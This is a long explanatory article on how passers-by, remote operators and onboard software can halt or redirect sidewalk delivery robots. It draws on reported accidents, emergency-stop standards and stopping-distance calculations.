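# How Bystanders Can Stop or Redirect Autonomous Delivery Robots: Stop Buttons, Signals and Social Cues

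## Who can control a delivery robot while it is on the pavement?

A delivery robot is a small, slow, wheeled vehicle that mostly drives itself along pavements and over crossings, usually carrying a takeaway meal or groceries. Someone at the shop loads it, and it drives to an agreed spot nearby, where the customer unlocks the compartment with a phone. If something goes wrong on the way, a passer-by may well be closer to the robot than anyone who works for the company that runs it.

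American planners and lawmakers call these machines personal delivery devices. *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, a briefing from about 2021 by the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, puts most of them at 2 to 3½ feet tall (roughly 60 to 105 cm), about 2 feet wide, and 50 to 200 pounds (23 to 90 kg) when empty. Most moved at walking pace or slower. Starship Technologies' robots are at the light end of that weight range. Wevolver, an engineering reference site, lists them at 697 by 569 by 571 mm and 35 kg, with a 10 kg load and a top speed of 6 km/h, a brisk walk.

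Serve Robotics, an American company that delivers for Uber Eats and DoorDash, builds a faster robot. Its third-generation model can reach 11 miles per hour (18 km/h), according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). That is a cyclist's speed, but robots usually travel below their top speed, and most of the state laws in the Center's briefing allowed no more than about 10 miles per hour on a sidewalk.

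Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), a company release from April, reports more than 3,000 robots at about 300 locations in eight countries, with 10 million deliveries to date and over 125,000 road crossings a day. Kataria (2026) reports in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* that Serve had roughly 2,050 robots in 44 American cities at the end of the first quarter. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026).

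The people who meet the robots are changing too. In 2026 Starship decided to move from American university campuses to grocery delivery. About 1,200 of its robots had worked on the campuses, and Food On Demand's *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations* reports that some of them will go to grocery partners. Avride is taking over 21 of the campuses, so students will still meet robots every day. But more of the people who meet them should now be shoppers, children and old people on ordinary streets, who have not had a term to get used to them.

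Three parties can halt or steer a robot while it is out: its own software, a remote operator and a bystander.

### The software

The software relies on sensor data. A Starship robot carries twelve cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Serve combines cameras and ultrasonic sensors with lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Starship Technologies says its robot slows when an object is beside it and stops completely when an object is in front. Engineers use the term "protective stop" for a halt that a machine makes by itself when its sensors detect a person or obstacle too close. Serve programs its robots to slow or stop when a pedestrian approaches from any direction, and to cross roads only at controlled junctions on the "walk" signal.

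The software reacts faster than any human because it checks the sensors continuously and can start braking a fraction of a second after it detects something. Serve also fits a mechanical brake that stops the robot if the power, electronics or computer fails.

That brake helps when the computer fails, but not when a working computer misreads the street. If the software misses an obstacle, the robot neither makes a protective stop nor detects that it should have. The Center's briefing warns that detection systems trained on too narrow a set of images have struggled to recognise darker-skinned people and women. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that the robots too often get the rules of the road or sidewalk wrong.

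Software can also fail by stopping when it shouldn't. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England and shot about 12 hours of video. In one clip, a pedestrian is walking behind a robot when it brakes hard at some markings on the ground, with no visible obstruction. The pedestrian throws out an arm for balance and only just avoids running into it. Elsewhere, scaffolding delayed a robot for a minute, and wheelie bins caused repeated halts of 30 seconds to more than a minute. A halted robot is an obstacle on a narrow pavement, so stopping when in doubt protects the robot more than the people around it.

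### The remote operator

A remote operator is a company worker who watches or drives robots from elsewhere over a mobile network. The operator sees live video from the robot's cameras and can take control when the software cannot handle a situation. At Serve, operators usually do this at road crossings and in spots the robot cannot get through. If the robot needs help in person, because it is damaged or its battery is too low to get home, the company sends a nearby team member.

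The operator adds human judgement. Coco Robotics, for example, openly advertises its human pilots. Its chief executive said in the New York Review of Architecture's *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* that if a wheelchair user needs the full width of the pavement and the robot cannot get out of the way, operators are trained to take over, turn the robot round and find the next gap where it fits.

People seem to watch the robots less of the time than they used to, though the companies' figures are hard to compare. An older safety page from Starship Technologies says that a remote assistant constantly monitors the robots. The April 2026 release says they make all those road crossings "without active human supervision". Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a page of investor research, repeats Starship's claim that its fleet runs autonomously more than 99% of the time. *CostNav* (2025), a navigation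 benchmark, reproduces an estimate from an earlier Serve filing that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. Starship's figure is a share of time and Serve's is a share of terrain, and both come from companies promoting their own robots. Still, the business model also suggests less supervision. Serve tells investors that its robots are cheaper to run because one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once, which means the supervisor is not watching every robot closely.

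Once an operator steps in, the handover can be quick. Sacra gives Coco's as under 300 milliseconds, but that excludes the time somebody needs to notice a problem, which is probably longer. Older systems were far slower, even without counting that time. The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery* described remote workers who sent instructions to Kiwibots, an early campus robot, every 5 to 10 seconds. At its top speed of 1.5 miles per hour, a Kiwibot travelled 3 to 7 metres between instructions.

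Remote control is vulnerable to connection problems. If the video lags, the operator sees where the robot was a moment ago, and if the link drops, the operator has no control. Operators also make mistakes, so Serve designed its automatic emergency braking to override a supervisor's command and stop the robot when the command risks a collision. The company also argues that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety.

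### The bystander

A bystander is a person near the robot who is neither its customer nor its operator. Researchers also use the term "incidentally copresent person", or InCoP. Pelikan and colleagues are wary of both terms and prefer "members of the street". They argue that "bystander" gives people a fixed role when what they are doing in the street keeps changing, and that a window cleaner's presence on the pavement is "incidental" only from the robot designer's point of view. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because a waiter who sees the robot every lunchtime knows far more about how it behaves than a tourist does. But "bystander" is useful for a question about control because it makes clear that the person is outside the company.

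Automated vehicles have moved goods around factories and warehouses for years, but there the people near them are employees. According to the Center's briefing, these staff work in a structured space and are trained in how the machines behave. Stopping a vehicle that is about to hit something is part of their job, and the vehicle is moving goods for their own employer.

Bystanders have had no training, and nobody has given them the task of supervising the robot or the authority to do it. There is also no shared goal, since a bystander wants to get to work or finish a window and may not care whether somebody's coffee arrives. Bystanders also have very little time. In one of the English clips, two pedestrians walking side by side drop into single file, squeeze past a lamp post and let the robot through, all in about seven seconds. Most people in the footage gave the robots hardly any attention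 beyond what they needed to avoid a collision.

Yet the bystander perceives things that the other two parties cannot. Someone on the spot can see where the cameras aren't pointing, hear a shout, and tell that a person is frightened or that a dog is about to bolt. But the bystander has no direct information about what the robot will do next. Customers and shop staff have an app that shows what the robot is doing, while everyone else has to work it out from how the robot moves.

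Many people are also unsure what the robot *ought* to be doing. Hardeman (2021), in *Encounters with a seemingly autonomous sidewalk delivery vehicle*, interviewed 46 pedestrians who had just met such a vehicle without warning. They disagreed about how it should behave and about who should have priority over whom. Someone who doesn't know whether a robot is supposed to give way can hardly be sure that it has failed to. (Few of them had felt threatened, so they had little reason to intervene anyway.)

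The table shows how far a robot travels during three delays at the top speeds of the Starship and Serve robots. The 0.3-second delay is Coco's handover time, applied to the other companies' robots for comparison. The other two delays are illustrative assumptions, and the distances exclude braking.

| Delay | At 6 km/h | At 18 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 seconds: control passes to a remote operator | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
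| 2 seconds: a bystander notices, decides and acts | 3.3 m | 10 m |
| 30 seconds: a bystander gets through by phone | 50 m | 150 m |

An alert person a few steps ahead of a robot moving at walking pace may have time to stop it. If the robot were travelling at 18 km/h, the same person would need to notice the problem from 10 metres away, and would have to run to catch the robot once it had passed.

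### Four things a bystander can do

People speak loosely of "intervening" with a robot, and the word covers acts that have little in common.

The everyday way to stop a moving robot is to stand in front of it. Pelikan and colleagues filmed young children doing this by accident when they crowded round a robot to inspect it. Blocking the robot's path triggers a protective stop, so it works only if the sensors detect the person and the software responds. A robot that has just failed to register one pedestrian may also fail to register someone who steps out to stop it. Even if it does stop, it can move again once the person moves away. An emergency stop, by contrast, is a control that a person operates, and it keeps the robot halted until someone deliberately resets it. Only some robots have one that the public can reach.

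**Redirecting** a robot means changing where it goes, by touch, gesture, speech or moving it. For example, a shopkeeper might take hold of a robot that is rolling towards an open cellar and swing it back along the pavement. The English researchers filmed a scene close to this, in which a robot approached a restaurant worker who was setting out traffic cones by an open basement door. The worker twice pulled a trolley in to make room, and waited for the robot to pass before placing a cone. The encounter lasted ten seconds, and the worker never touched the robot.

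Passers-by sometimes help a robot that is stuck. Pelikan and colleagues recorded a video of someone interrupting a walk to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot that couldn't press it. They also cite earlier studies in which people moved obstacles out of a robot's way or pushed it along. The robot at the crossing was standing still and threatened nobody, there was no hurry, and the helper was completing the delivery rather than interrupting it. Such help therefore doesn't show that the public will act as a safety check. Separate evidence is needed on whether the same person would step in front of a moving robot on a guess that it was about to hurt someone.

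Some acts are hard to classify. A window cleaner in the same footage stopped work and made room for a robot, which then seemed to slow down instead of passing. The cleaner said "Hurry up" and gave it a little kick. A clip of the kick alone would look like an attack on the robot, but the cleaner had been trying to let it through.

In the American states that the Center reviewed, a robot must carry a label with the operator's name, contact details and an identification number. A person who finds a robot parked across a kerb ramp can call the company, read out the number and ask for someone to move it. The call alerts a remote operator, who may not have known about the problem and can then drive the robot away or send a colleague. Calling is close to useless when the robot is still moving, because the caller has to read the label as it rolls away, and after half a minute on the phone even the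 slower machine has travelled 50 metres.

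## When would it have helped if a person nearby could stop the robot?

Stopping a delivery robot helps only if someone sees the danger in time and the robot is safer standing still than moving. In most of the well-known accidents with these robots, at least one of these conditions was missing.

These accidents are a skewed sample, because the public knows about them through an injury, some damage or a video that spread. If a shopper blocks a robot before it rolls into a pushchair, no newspaper reports it. The cases can therefore show which kind of control would have helped, but not how often bystanders already prevent accidents. Where no witness gave a time, the number of seconds given below is a rough estimate based on the robot's speed and the layout of the scene.

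### Robots that were standing still

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot stood on the kerb ramp at the far side. Ackerman wrote in CityLab (2019) that it wasn't crossing with the other pedestrians and didn't move when the walk signal was about to end. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She escaped by driving her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which gives a painful jolt and can leave the chair stuck halfway.

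Ackerman said the robots routinely waited in the ramps before crossing. Starship apologised the next morning and said it did not intend them to wait there, according to The Pitt News. The company issued a new statement after reviewing footage from the robot's camera. KDKA's *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* reported that by the time testing resumed on the Friday, Starship had also changed the robots' route maps to leave extra space at crossings. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month, according to The Spoon.

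The other pedestrians could see both the robot and Ackerman coming. Four lanes take ten seconds or more to cross at walking pace, so anyone who reached the kerb ahead of her had some time to act. But they also had to realise that the ramp was her only good way off the road, which is easy to miss for someone who steps up kerbs without thinking. Somebody then needed to push the robot aside. A Starship robot weighs about 35 kg empty, so it is probably light enough for one strong adult to shove or two people to lift. A stop button would have been useless because the robot had already stopped, and an emergency stop would have fixed it in place on the ramp until somebody reset it.

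A robot that stops because of a person can cause a milder version of the same trouble. Girma (2020), who walks with a guide dog, describes turning round on a pavement to face a delivery robot, which stopped about a foot from the dog's nose. Girma hoped it would identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was, and the dog eventually sat down. If the robot was making a protective stop, Girma may have kept it there by waiting for it to leave.

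Bystanders in Miami had far longer to act. On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco robot sat motionless on the Brightline passenger railway tracks until a train crushed it. Guillermo Dapelo, a passerby who filmed the collision, said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). An Uber Eats courier had phoned the company to report the robot's location, and the train arrived within minutes.

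Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure". Landymore's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* quotes the company's vice president, Carl Hansen, who added that human safety pilots monitor the robots in real time and that the robots had been crossing the same tracks several times a day. If a pilot was watching, Coco should have known about the robot well before the courier rang. Whether or not one was, a pilot can't drive a robot whose hardware has failed, however quickly the company can hand over control, so someone had to fetch it.

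Knese (2026), in *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, reports that bystanders could not intervene because the train was approaching. Knese puts the collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, but Patronis (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to the federal transport safety board about the accident, gives Miami and 15 January, a Thursday. Dapelo's account agrees with the letter, so Miami is very likely right.

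The people standing there had a quarter of an hour, enough time to drag a robot off a railway line, at least if its wheels turn or several people lift together, but they didn't know they had that long. Patronis notes that nobody reported an injury, but someone might have been hurt if they had climbed onto the track to move the robot. Stopping the train would have been most useful, so a call to the railway might have done more good than the call to the robot's owner that Dapelo mentioned.

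The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI systems, lists an earlier accident of the same kind on its *Starship Technologies* page. In March 2022, a freight train hit a Starship robot that had become stranded at a railway crossing in Oregon.

Sometimes there are too many robots for one person to help. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed several Coco robots clustered across the pavement. Coco told ABC7 Los Angeles (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026) that an error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station. Pressing stop buttons would only have made the temporary jam last longer.

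In Los Angeles, by contrast, a bystander got a robot moving when it should have stayed still. Police had taped off the area around Hollywood High School in 2022 after reports of a shooting there. William Gude, who runs an account that films the city's police, recorded a Serve robot waiting at the tape on a street corner. Someone lifted the tape, and the robot rolled through the crime scene.

Serve's account fits the video. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told TechCrunch (*This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have because humans told it*, 2022) that a remote operator had taken over at the junction, as company policy required at every junction. The operator paused at the tape, but decided to cross when bystanders raised it and apparently waved the robot through. Kashani said the robot would never have crossed by itself.

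The people on the pavement changed this robot's course by persuading its operator, although they had no button and probably didn't know that a human was watching them through its cameras. The decision may well have looked reasonable to the operator, because people at the scene usually know more about it than someone watching a video feed, and a person who lifts a barrier appears to have the authority to do so. Kashani conceded that the incident should not have happened and promised rules for what operators should do when someone tries to wave a robot through a barricade. He also suggested software that would recognise police officers and remind the operator of the local law.

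The bystanders in Los Angeles made a mistake by helping a robot that looked stuck. Anyone who understood what the tape meant could have corrected the mistake by holding the tape down or standing behind it. There was no great hurry, since the robot had been waiting at the corner.

### Robots that were moving

On Sunday 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter on Grand Avenue in Chicago and shattered a panel, scattering glass over the pavement. A Coco robot hit another Chicago bus shelter in a separate accident. Nobody reported injuries from either, according to the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026).

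Serve later said that all three of its sensor systems had failed to detect the glass wall, according to the AI Incident Database's entry on the crash (2026). Those were presumably the cameras, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. Light passes through clean glass, so it isn't very surprising that the cameras and lidar missed it. Ultrasound normally bounces off glass, but at a shallow angle the echo may not return to the sensor. Serve changed how its robots operate near bus stops and updated their sensing hardware and software. It also bought an advertisement on the broken shelter to apologise.

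A person waiting for the bus could see the robot approaching the glass but could not tell that it had failed to detect the panel. Delivery robots routinely drive up to obstacles before turning or braking, so one heading for a shelter looks normal until it is too close to turn. At walking pace, that leaves perhaps a second to react. Someone who stepped in front of the robot would probably have stopped it, because its sensors had failed on a transparent wall and not on a human body, but nobody would have had a reason to do so any earlier. The person best placed to notice might also have been sitting on the other side of the glass.

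The accident in Tallinn hurt more people than any of the others. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot operated by Starship entered the crossing at Luise and Tehnika streets against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers on the bus fell, and Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company, said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

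Starship said the robot had misread the signal. The company blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, and announced software changes. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said, "There are many lessons to be learned" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*).

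Tallinn Transport said that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot coming. But robots approach crossings many times a day, and this one's mistake became visible only when it left the kerb on red. At 6 km/h it would then have been out of arm's reach within about a second, and anyone who followed it would have been walking in front of a bus.

To help, a stop button would also have had to stop the robot before it reached the traffic lane. The passengers fell because the driver braked. If somebody had stopped the robot in the lane, the driver would still have had to brake, and the robot would have stayed in the way for longer. Once it was in the road, only getting it out of the bus's path would have helped.

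Kaper (2026) reports in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that the camera on the bus recorded the robot being pushed across the roadway. The two companies give different accounts of what happened next. Tallinn Transport said the robot left before the police arrived, which might be an offence. Starship said the telemetry (data the robot sends to the company) placed the robot at the roadside, out of danger, for several minutes after the crash. The Machine Record's wording, that the robot "was moved" there, could mean that the software, a remote operator or a passer-by moved it. Both accounts could be true if the robot waited for a few minutes and then drove off before the police came. In that case, a bystander could have helped by stopping the robot once it was clear of the traffic and keeping it there for the police.

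In October 2025, an Avride robot delivering for Uber Eats in Jersey City collided with a cyclist in an on-street bike lane. The cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. According to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre, the robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, but a bystander stopped it.

The centre does not describe how the bystander did it or give any explanation from Avride for the crash. It cites the company's general position that the robots need no continuous oversight and can handle most challenges by themselves. The robots weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and travel at up to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), so an adult can catch one at a jog and has a fair chance of holding it.

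Of these cases, Jersey City is the closest to a member of the public stopping a moving robot. The decision was easy because an injured person was already on the ground, so the bystander did not have to guess whether the robot was about to do something wrong. Stopping the robot came too late to prevent the collarbone injury, but it kept the robot at the scene, where the cyclist and the police could establish whose it was and what condition it was in.

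Before the collision, an onlooker would have had very little time to stop the robot. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 11 metres in two seconds. Someone who saw the robot enter the bike lane when the cyclist was that close would have done better to shout at the cyclist, who could brake or swerve, than to run after the robot.

A stop button would have been most useful at Arizona State University in September 2023, when a Starship robot abruptly changed direction and ran into a university employee, who fell and was hurt. The robot began to drive away, then reversed again and headed back towards her while she was still on the ground, according to a police report obtained by 404 Media (*Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize*). Starship offered her its insurance details and some promo codes. Wilkins mentions an Arizona lawsuit that may concern this event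 or one very like it, in which a 73-year-old woman alleges that a Starship robot pushed her over and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

Nobody could have anticipated the first blow. After it, everyone nearby knew that the robot was dangerous, and they probably had several seconds to act while it drove off and came back. Stepping behind the robot would have been a poor way to stop it, because it had just reversed into one person and could not be trusted to detect another. An emergency stop that did not depend on the sensors could have prevented the second approach if someone had been close enough to press it.

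### Which of these could a bystander have changed?

Some accidents appear twice in the table because the answer changed as they unfolded. The times are estimates, except for the 15 minutes in Miami.

| Incident | Time to act once the problem was visible | Would halting the robot have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago: robot nears the glass shelter | About 1 second | Yes, but almost nobody could have reacted |
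| Jersey City: robot enters the bike lane | 1 or 2 seconds | Possibly, but a shout to the cyclist had better odds |
| Tallinn: robot leaves the kerb on red | About 1 second | Yes, if someone was already beside it |
| Tallinn: robot is in the bus's lane | A few seconds | No, it needed to leave the lane |
| Arizona: robot reverses a second time | Several seconds | Yes |
| Los Angeles: robot waits at police tape | As long as it waited | Yes, it only had to stay halted |
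| Jersey City: robot leaves after the crash | As long as someone could keep up | Yes, for the aftermath only |
| Pittsburgh: robot stands on the ramp | 10 seconds or more | No, it needed moving |
| Miami: robot stands on the railway | About 15 minutes | No, it needed moving |

The Chicago crash and the first collision in Jersey City happened too fast for an ordinary bystander to stop the robot. The Tallinn case was similar in practice, because only someone who happened to be standing next to the robot and watching the signal had a chance to stop it. Most of the injuries happened in these three cases. A better stop button would have changed little, since each robot looked normal until a second or two before the damage. Preventing accidents like these requires better software, or a rule that keeps robots away from junctions and glass walls they can't handle.

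Stopping the robot would have helped in Arizona and Los Angeles, and it did help after the crash in Jersey City. In Arizona and Jersey City the robot had already hit someone, and in Los Angeles there was police tape across its path. People could see the problem without knowing anything about robots. These cases suggest that a public stop control has a modest but real use in preventing a second injury or holding a robot at the scene after the first. Preventing the first injury would be much harder for people nearby, because they would have to act on suspicion when the robot usually turns out to be fine.

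In Pittsburgh and Miami, as in Oregon, the stopped robot was itself the hazard, and people nearby probably had more time to act than in any of the collisions. They needed a way to move the robot, by pushing it, lifting it, or reaching a remote operator who could drive it away at once. Ackerman, for example, needed somebody to push the robot a metre to one side. But people can push a robot only if its wheels turn and lift it only if it is light enough, and a remote operator cannot move it if the hardware has failed. An emergency stop can make the problem worse if it locks the wheels.

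## What happens when someone presses a stop button?

An emergency stop halts a machine by cutting power to its motors. The design rules come mostly from factories. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard better known as ISO 13850, requires the stop to be available at all times, respond to a single human action, and override everything else the machine is doing. The standard covers almost every kind of machine, but it suits a factory lathe better than a delivery robot, which could stop halfway across a road.

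### From the button to the brakes

The button has a latch that holds it in after someone pushes it, so the robot doesn't drive off as soon as the person lets go. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching and a manual reset compulsory in the second edition of the standard.

The stop button is connected to a safety circuit that is separate from the software that steers the robot. In a typical design, current flowing through this circuit keeps a relay closed, which lets the motors draw power. Pushing the button breaks the circuit, which opens the relay and cuts power to the motors. A broken wire has the same effect, so the robot stops instead of running without a working emergency stop. An electrical fault can weld the contacts inside the button together. Switch makers therefore design the button to force the contacts apart, according to IDEC's *Engineered for compliance with ISO 13850*.

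A machine can keep rolling after its motors lose power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the area during this "coast down period". A delivery robot therefore needs a brake, preferably one that a spring closes when the power goes off.

When someone presses a stop button, the robot's computer and radio should stay on. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes two emergency stops for the robot that won this competition for remotely operated robots. A wireless stop cut power to the wheeled base, so that a person could push the robot around. A button on the robot disconnected the battery and shut down everything, including the sensors and the control computer. If a delivery robot had only the second kind, its remote operator would lose the video just when a bystander pressed the button to report a problem.

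The operator also needs an alert. The safety standard of the Robot Delivery Association, Japan's industry body, includes one (*遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況*, 2023). The alert will matter more if operators watch the robots less. The association is studying a move from one operator constantly watching four robots to one handling more robots without constant watching, according to its activity report, *活動報告*, which has figures up to May 2026.

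Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, drove two rubbish-bin robots around New York plazas by hidden remote control. They thought a physical stop button "counter-intuitive" on a mobile robot, so their drivers had to hold down a button on a gamepad, and letting go stopped the motors. In early tests, a robot that went out of range just before the stop command arrived kept carrying out the previous command. The team then added a watchdog timer to the motor controller, which shuts down the motors after one second without a signal. At 6 km/h, a robot travels 1.7 metres in that second. The best argument for a button wired into the robot is that it needs no radio link.

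### Which kind of stop?

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. In category 0, the motors lose power immediately. In category 1, they stay powered while they brake the machine and lose power once it has stopped. In category 2, they brake the machine and stay powered afterwards. Designers may use category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, depending on their risk assessment, but wenglor's *Stop Category* notes that category 2 is not allowed for shutting a machine down in the event of danger.

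| Category | On a slope | On a crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: power off at once | Safe only if a brake closes without power | Robot stays in the road until someone resets or moves it |
| 1: brake, then power off | Best choice, if a brake then holds the robot | Same problem, though the robot stops under better control |
| 2: brake, power stays on | Robot may roll if the power or controller fails | Robot can drive off at once, but this cannot serve as an emergency stop |

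The brake is essential on slopes. On a kerb ramp with a gradient of 1 in 12, gravity accelerates a robot downhill at about 0.8 m/s², and rolling resistance reduces this by perhaps 0.2 m/s². A robot that loses power at 6 km/h with no working brake would be travelling at more than 10 km/h two seconds later.

Category 1 has its own weakness, because the robot relies on its motors and their controller to slow down, and one of these may be what has failed. A timer that cuts the power can limit the damage. The *Product manual* for the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, describes a category 1 stop that removes power after about one second, although the category's general definition calls for waiting until the robot has stopped. A similar timer would suit a delivery robot that brakes at 2 m/s², since it needs only 0.83 seconds to stop from 6 km/h, and a spring brake could take over when the power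 is cut.

A protective stop, which the robot's own sensors trigger, may leave the motors powered. This is useful on a crossing because the robot can move off as soon as its path is clear. Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop only complements such safeguards, so a company can't install a stop button instead of adequate sensors.

### How far does the robot travel before it stops?

The stopping distance is

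d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

If a robot starts braking 0.2 seconds after someone presses the button and slows at 2 m/s², its stopping distance from 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) on level ground is about 1.0 metre. It travels 0.33 metres during the delay and 0.69 metres while braking. The delay and braking rate are illustrative values, not measurements from any company's robot. On a 1-in-12 downhill ramp, gravity cancels 0.8 m/s² of the braking, and the stopping distance rises to 1.5 metres. At 18 km/h on level ground, the stopping distance is 7.3 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

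Starship once gave a much shorter stopping distance. Its marketing manager, Henry Harris-Burland, said the robot would come to "a slow stop" within 30 centimetres if the system failed, according to New Equipment Digest's *Are We Safe with Robots?* (2016). The article puts the robot's speed at about four miles per hour (1.8 m/s). Stopping from that speed in 30 centimetres would be abrupt, because it takes a deceleration of about 5.3 m/s², more than half the acceleration due to gravity. If braking began after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot would already have travelled 36 centimetres. The 30-centimetre figure may apply to a lower speed.

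### Can anyone reach the button in time?

Reaching the button is a bigger problem than the metre a robot travels while braking. Police in Shimane, a Japanese prefecture, define controlling a delivery robot "remotely" as doing so from too far away to stop it immediately, which generally means more than about 1 to 2 metres (Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について*, 2024).

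Someone walking at 1.4 m/s can't catch a robot driving away at 1.67 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s gains 1.33 m/s on it, so a runner who starts 5 metres behind catches it in 3.75 seconds. The robot travels 6.3 metres in that time and another metre while it stops, which is enough to cross two traffic lanes.

| Bystander, 5 m from the robot | Robot's speed | Time to reach it | Robot travels meanwhile |
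| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks towards an approaching robot | 6 km/h | 1.6 s | 2.7 m |
| Runs after it at once | 6 km/h | 3.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Hesitates for 1 second, then runs | 6 km/h | 6 s | 10 m |
| Walks after it | 6 km/h | Never | – |
| Runs after it | 18 km/h | Never | – |

The robot travels almost 4 metres during that second of hesitation, several times the distance better brakes could save at this speed. The button is most useful when the robot is approaching the person or is already beside them.

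Slower robots would help, though less than one might expect. The warehouse workers Fraune and Knepper spoke to for *But Where Are You Going?!* wanted robots to go no faster than a brisk walk, about 1.3 m/s, and slower near people. Even at that speed, a walker would need 50 seconds to catch up with a robot 5 metres ahead. During early testing of its Proteus warehouse robots, Amazon kept two chaperones near each one to stop it if it did something unexpected.

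### Where should the button be, and what should it look like?

ISO recommends mounting a hand-operated emergency stop between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, according to IDEC's *ISO13850*, which reproduces the clauses on design. Panasonic's Hakobo is 1.05 metres tall, according to the company's *自動配送ロボット「ハコボ」*, so it has plenty of room for a button in that range. A Starship robot, at about 0.6 metres, barely reaches the minimum. Adults may not see a button that low. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports that when researchers walked beside a roughly knee-high robot on crowded streets, very few pedestrians looked down, and the robot often came close to hitting people.

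The best place for a stop button is probably on top of the robot or on a short mast. A button on the back of a departing robot moves away from the person pushing it, whereas the ground resists a downward push. A button on top can also be reached from either end, and Japanese law requires that the button be easy to operate from both front and rear. Other kinds of robot offer little guidance on where to look for the button. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026) points out that Pepper, a humanoid robot, has its emergency button on its back below the neck, while TIAGo has one on its base.

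ISO specifies that an emergency stop button should be red, on a yellow background where practicable. The American and European electrical standards agree, and the American one reserves that combination for emergency stops, according to a comparison of the clauses by the engineering magazine In Compliance. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, adds that ordinary stop buttons should preferably be black, grey or white. A company that wants to offer the public a "pause" button rather than an emergency stop should therefore not make it red.

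ISO advises against text or symbols on the button or its background. IDEC explains that workers speak many languages and may hesitate over words they can't read. Leaving the button unlabelled makes sense when everyone has learned what red on yellow means, but a passer-by may recognise the button and still not know who is allowed to press it. A short instruction with a picture beside the yellow area would explain this and keep the button itself plain.

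The button should be easy enough for a child or a frail person to press, but not so easy that a shopping bag sets it off. ISO prefers to prevent accidental presses by placing the button away from busy areas, and permits a protective collar only if other measures are impracticable. A pavement is a busy area, so a shallow collar may well be justified. The button should also be away from the lid, because the researchers on those crowded streets saw pedestrians casually opening the food compartments of parked robots.

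### What happens when untrained people use one?

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether untrained passers-by can find and press an emergency stop on a moving delivery robot. The most similar experiments each cover only part of this task.

In *CALM* (2026), seated participants pressed a mouse button when they wanted an approaching robot to stop, and the researchers measured how far away it stopped. This is a good way to measure how close people will let a robot come, but the participants already had the button in their hands and knew they were supposed to press it.

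People can have doubts about using a stop button even when they've been given one to hold. In *Somatic Safety* (2025), dancers moved with robot arms while other people stood by with red stop buttons. One operator watched intently with her hand over the button, and pressed it when the arm came close to a dancer's thigh. She said afterwards that she had been unsure whether she had "pressed it properly", and that she had worried about spoiling the dancer's fun. A click, a light and an immediate stop would settle the first worry. Bystanders on a pavement may worry less about interrupting a delivery, though stopping a stranger's robot is awkward in its own way.

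People also stop robots unintentionally. In an experiment with 38 users reported in *Help, Anyone?* (2016), people accidentally pressed a robot's bumper several times, which applied its brakes and briefly left it unable to move.

Escalators provide better evidence about the public, since anyone may press their stop buttons. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies people's failure to use the buttons as one of the main problems. After a death on a Boston escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, though one incident can't prove it. A delivery robot, unlike an escalator, can move away from the bystander, and at 6 km/h it would travel 200 metres in two minutes.

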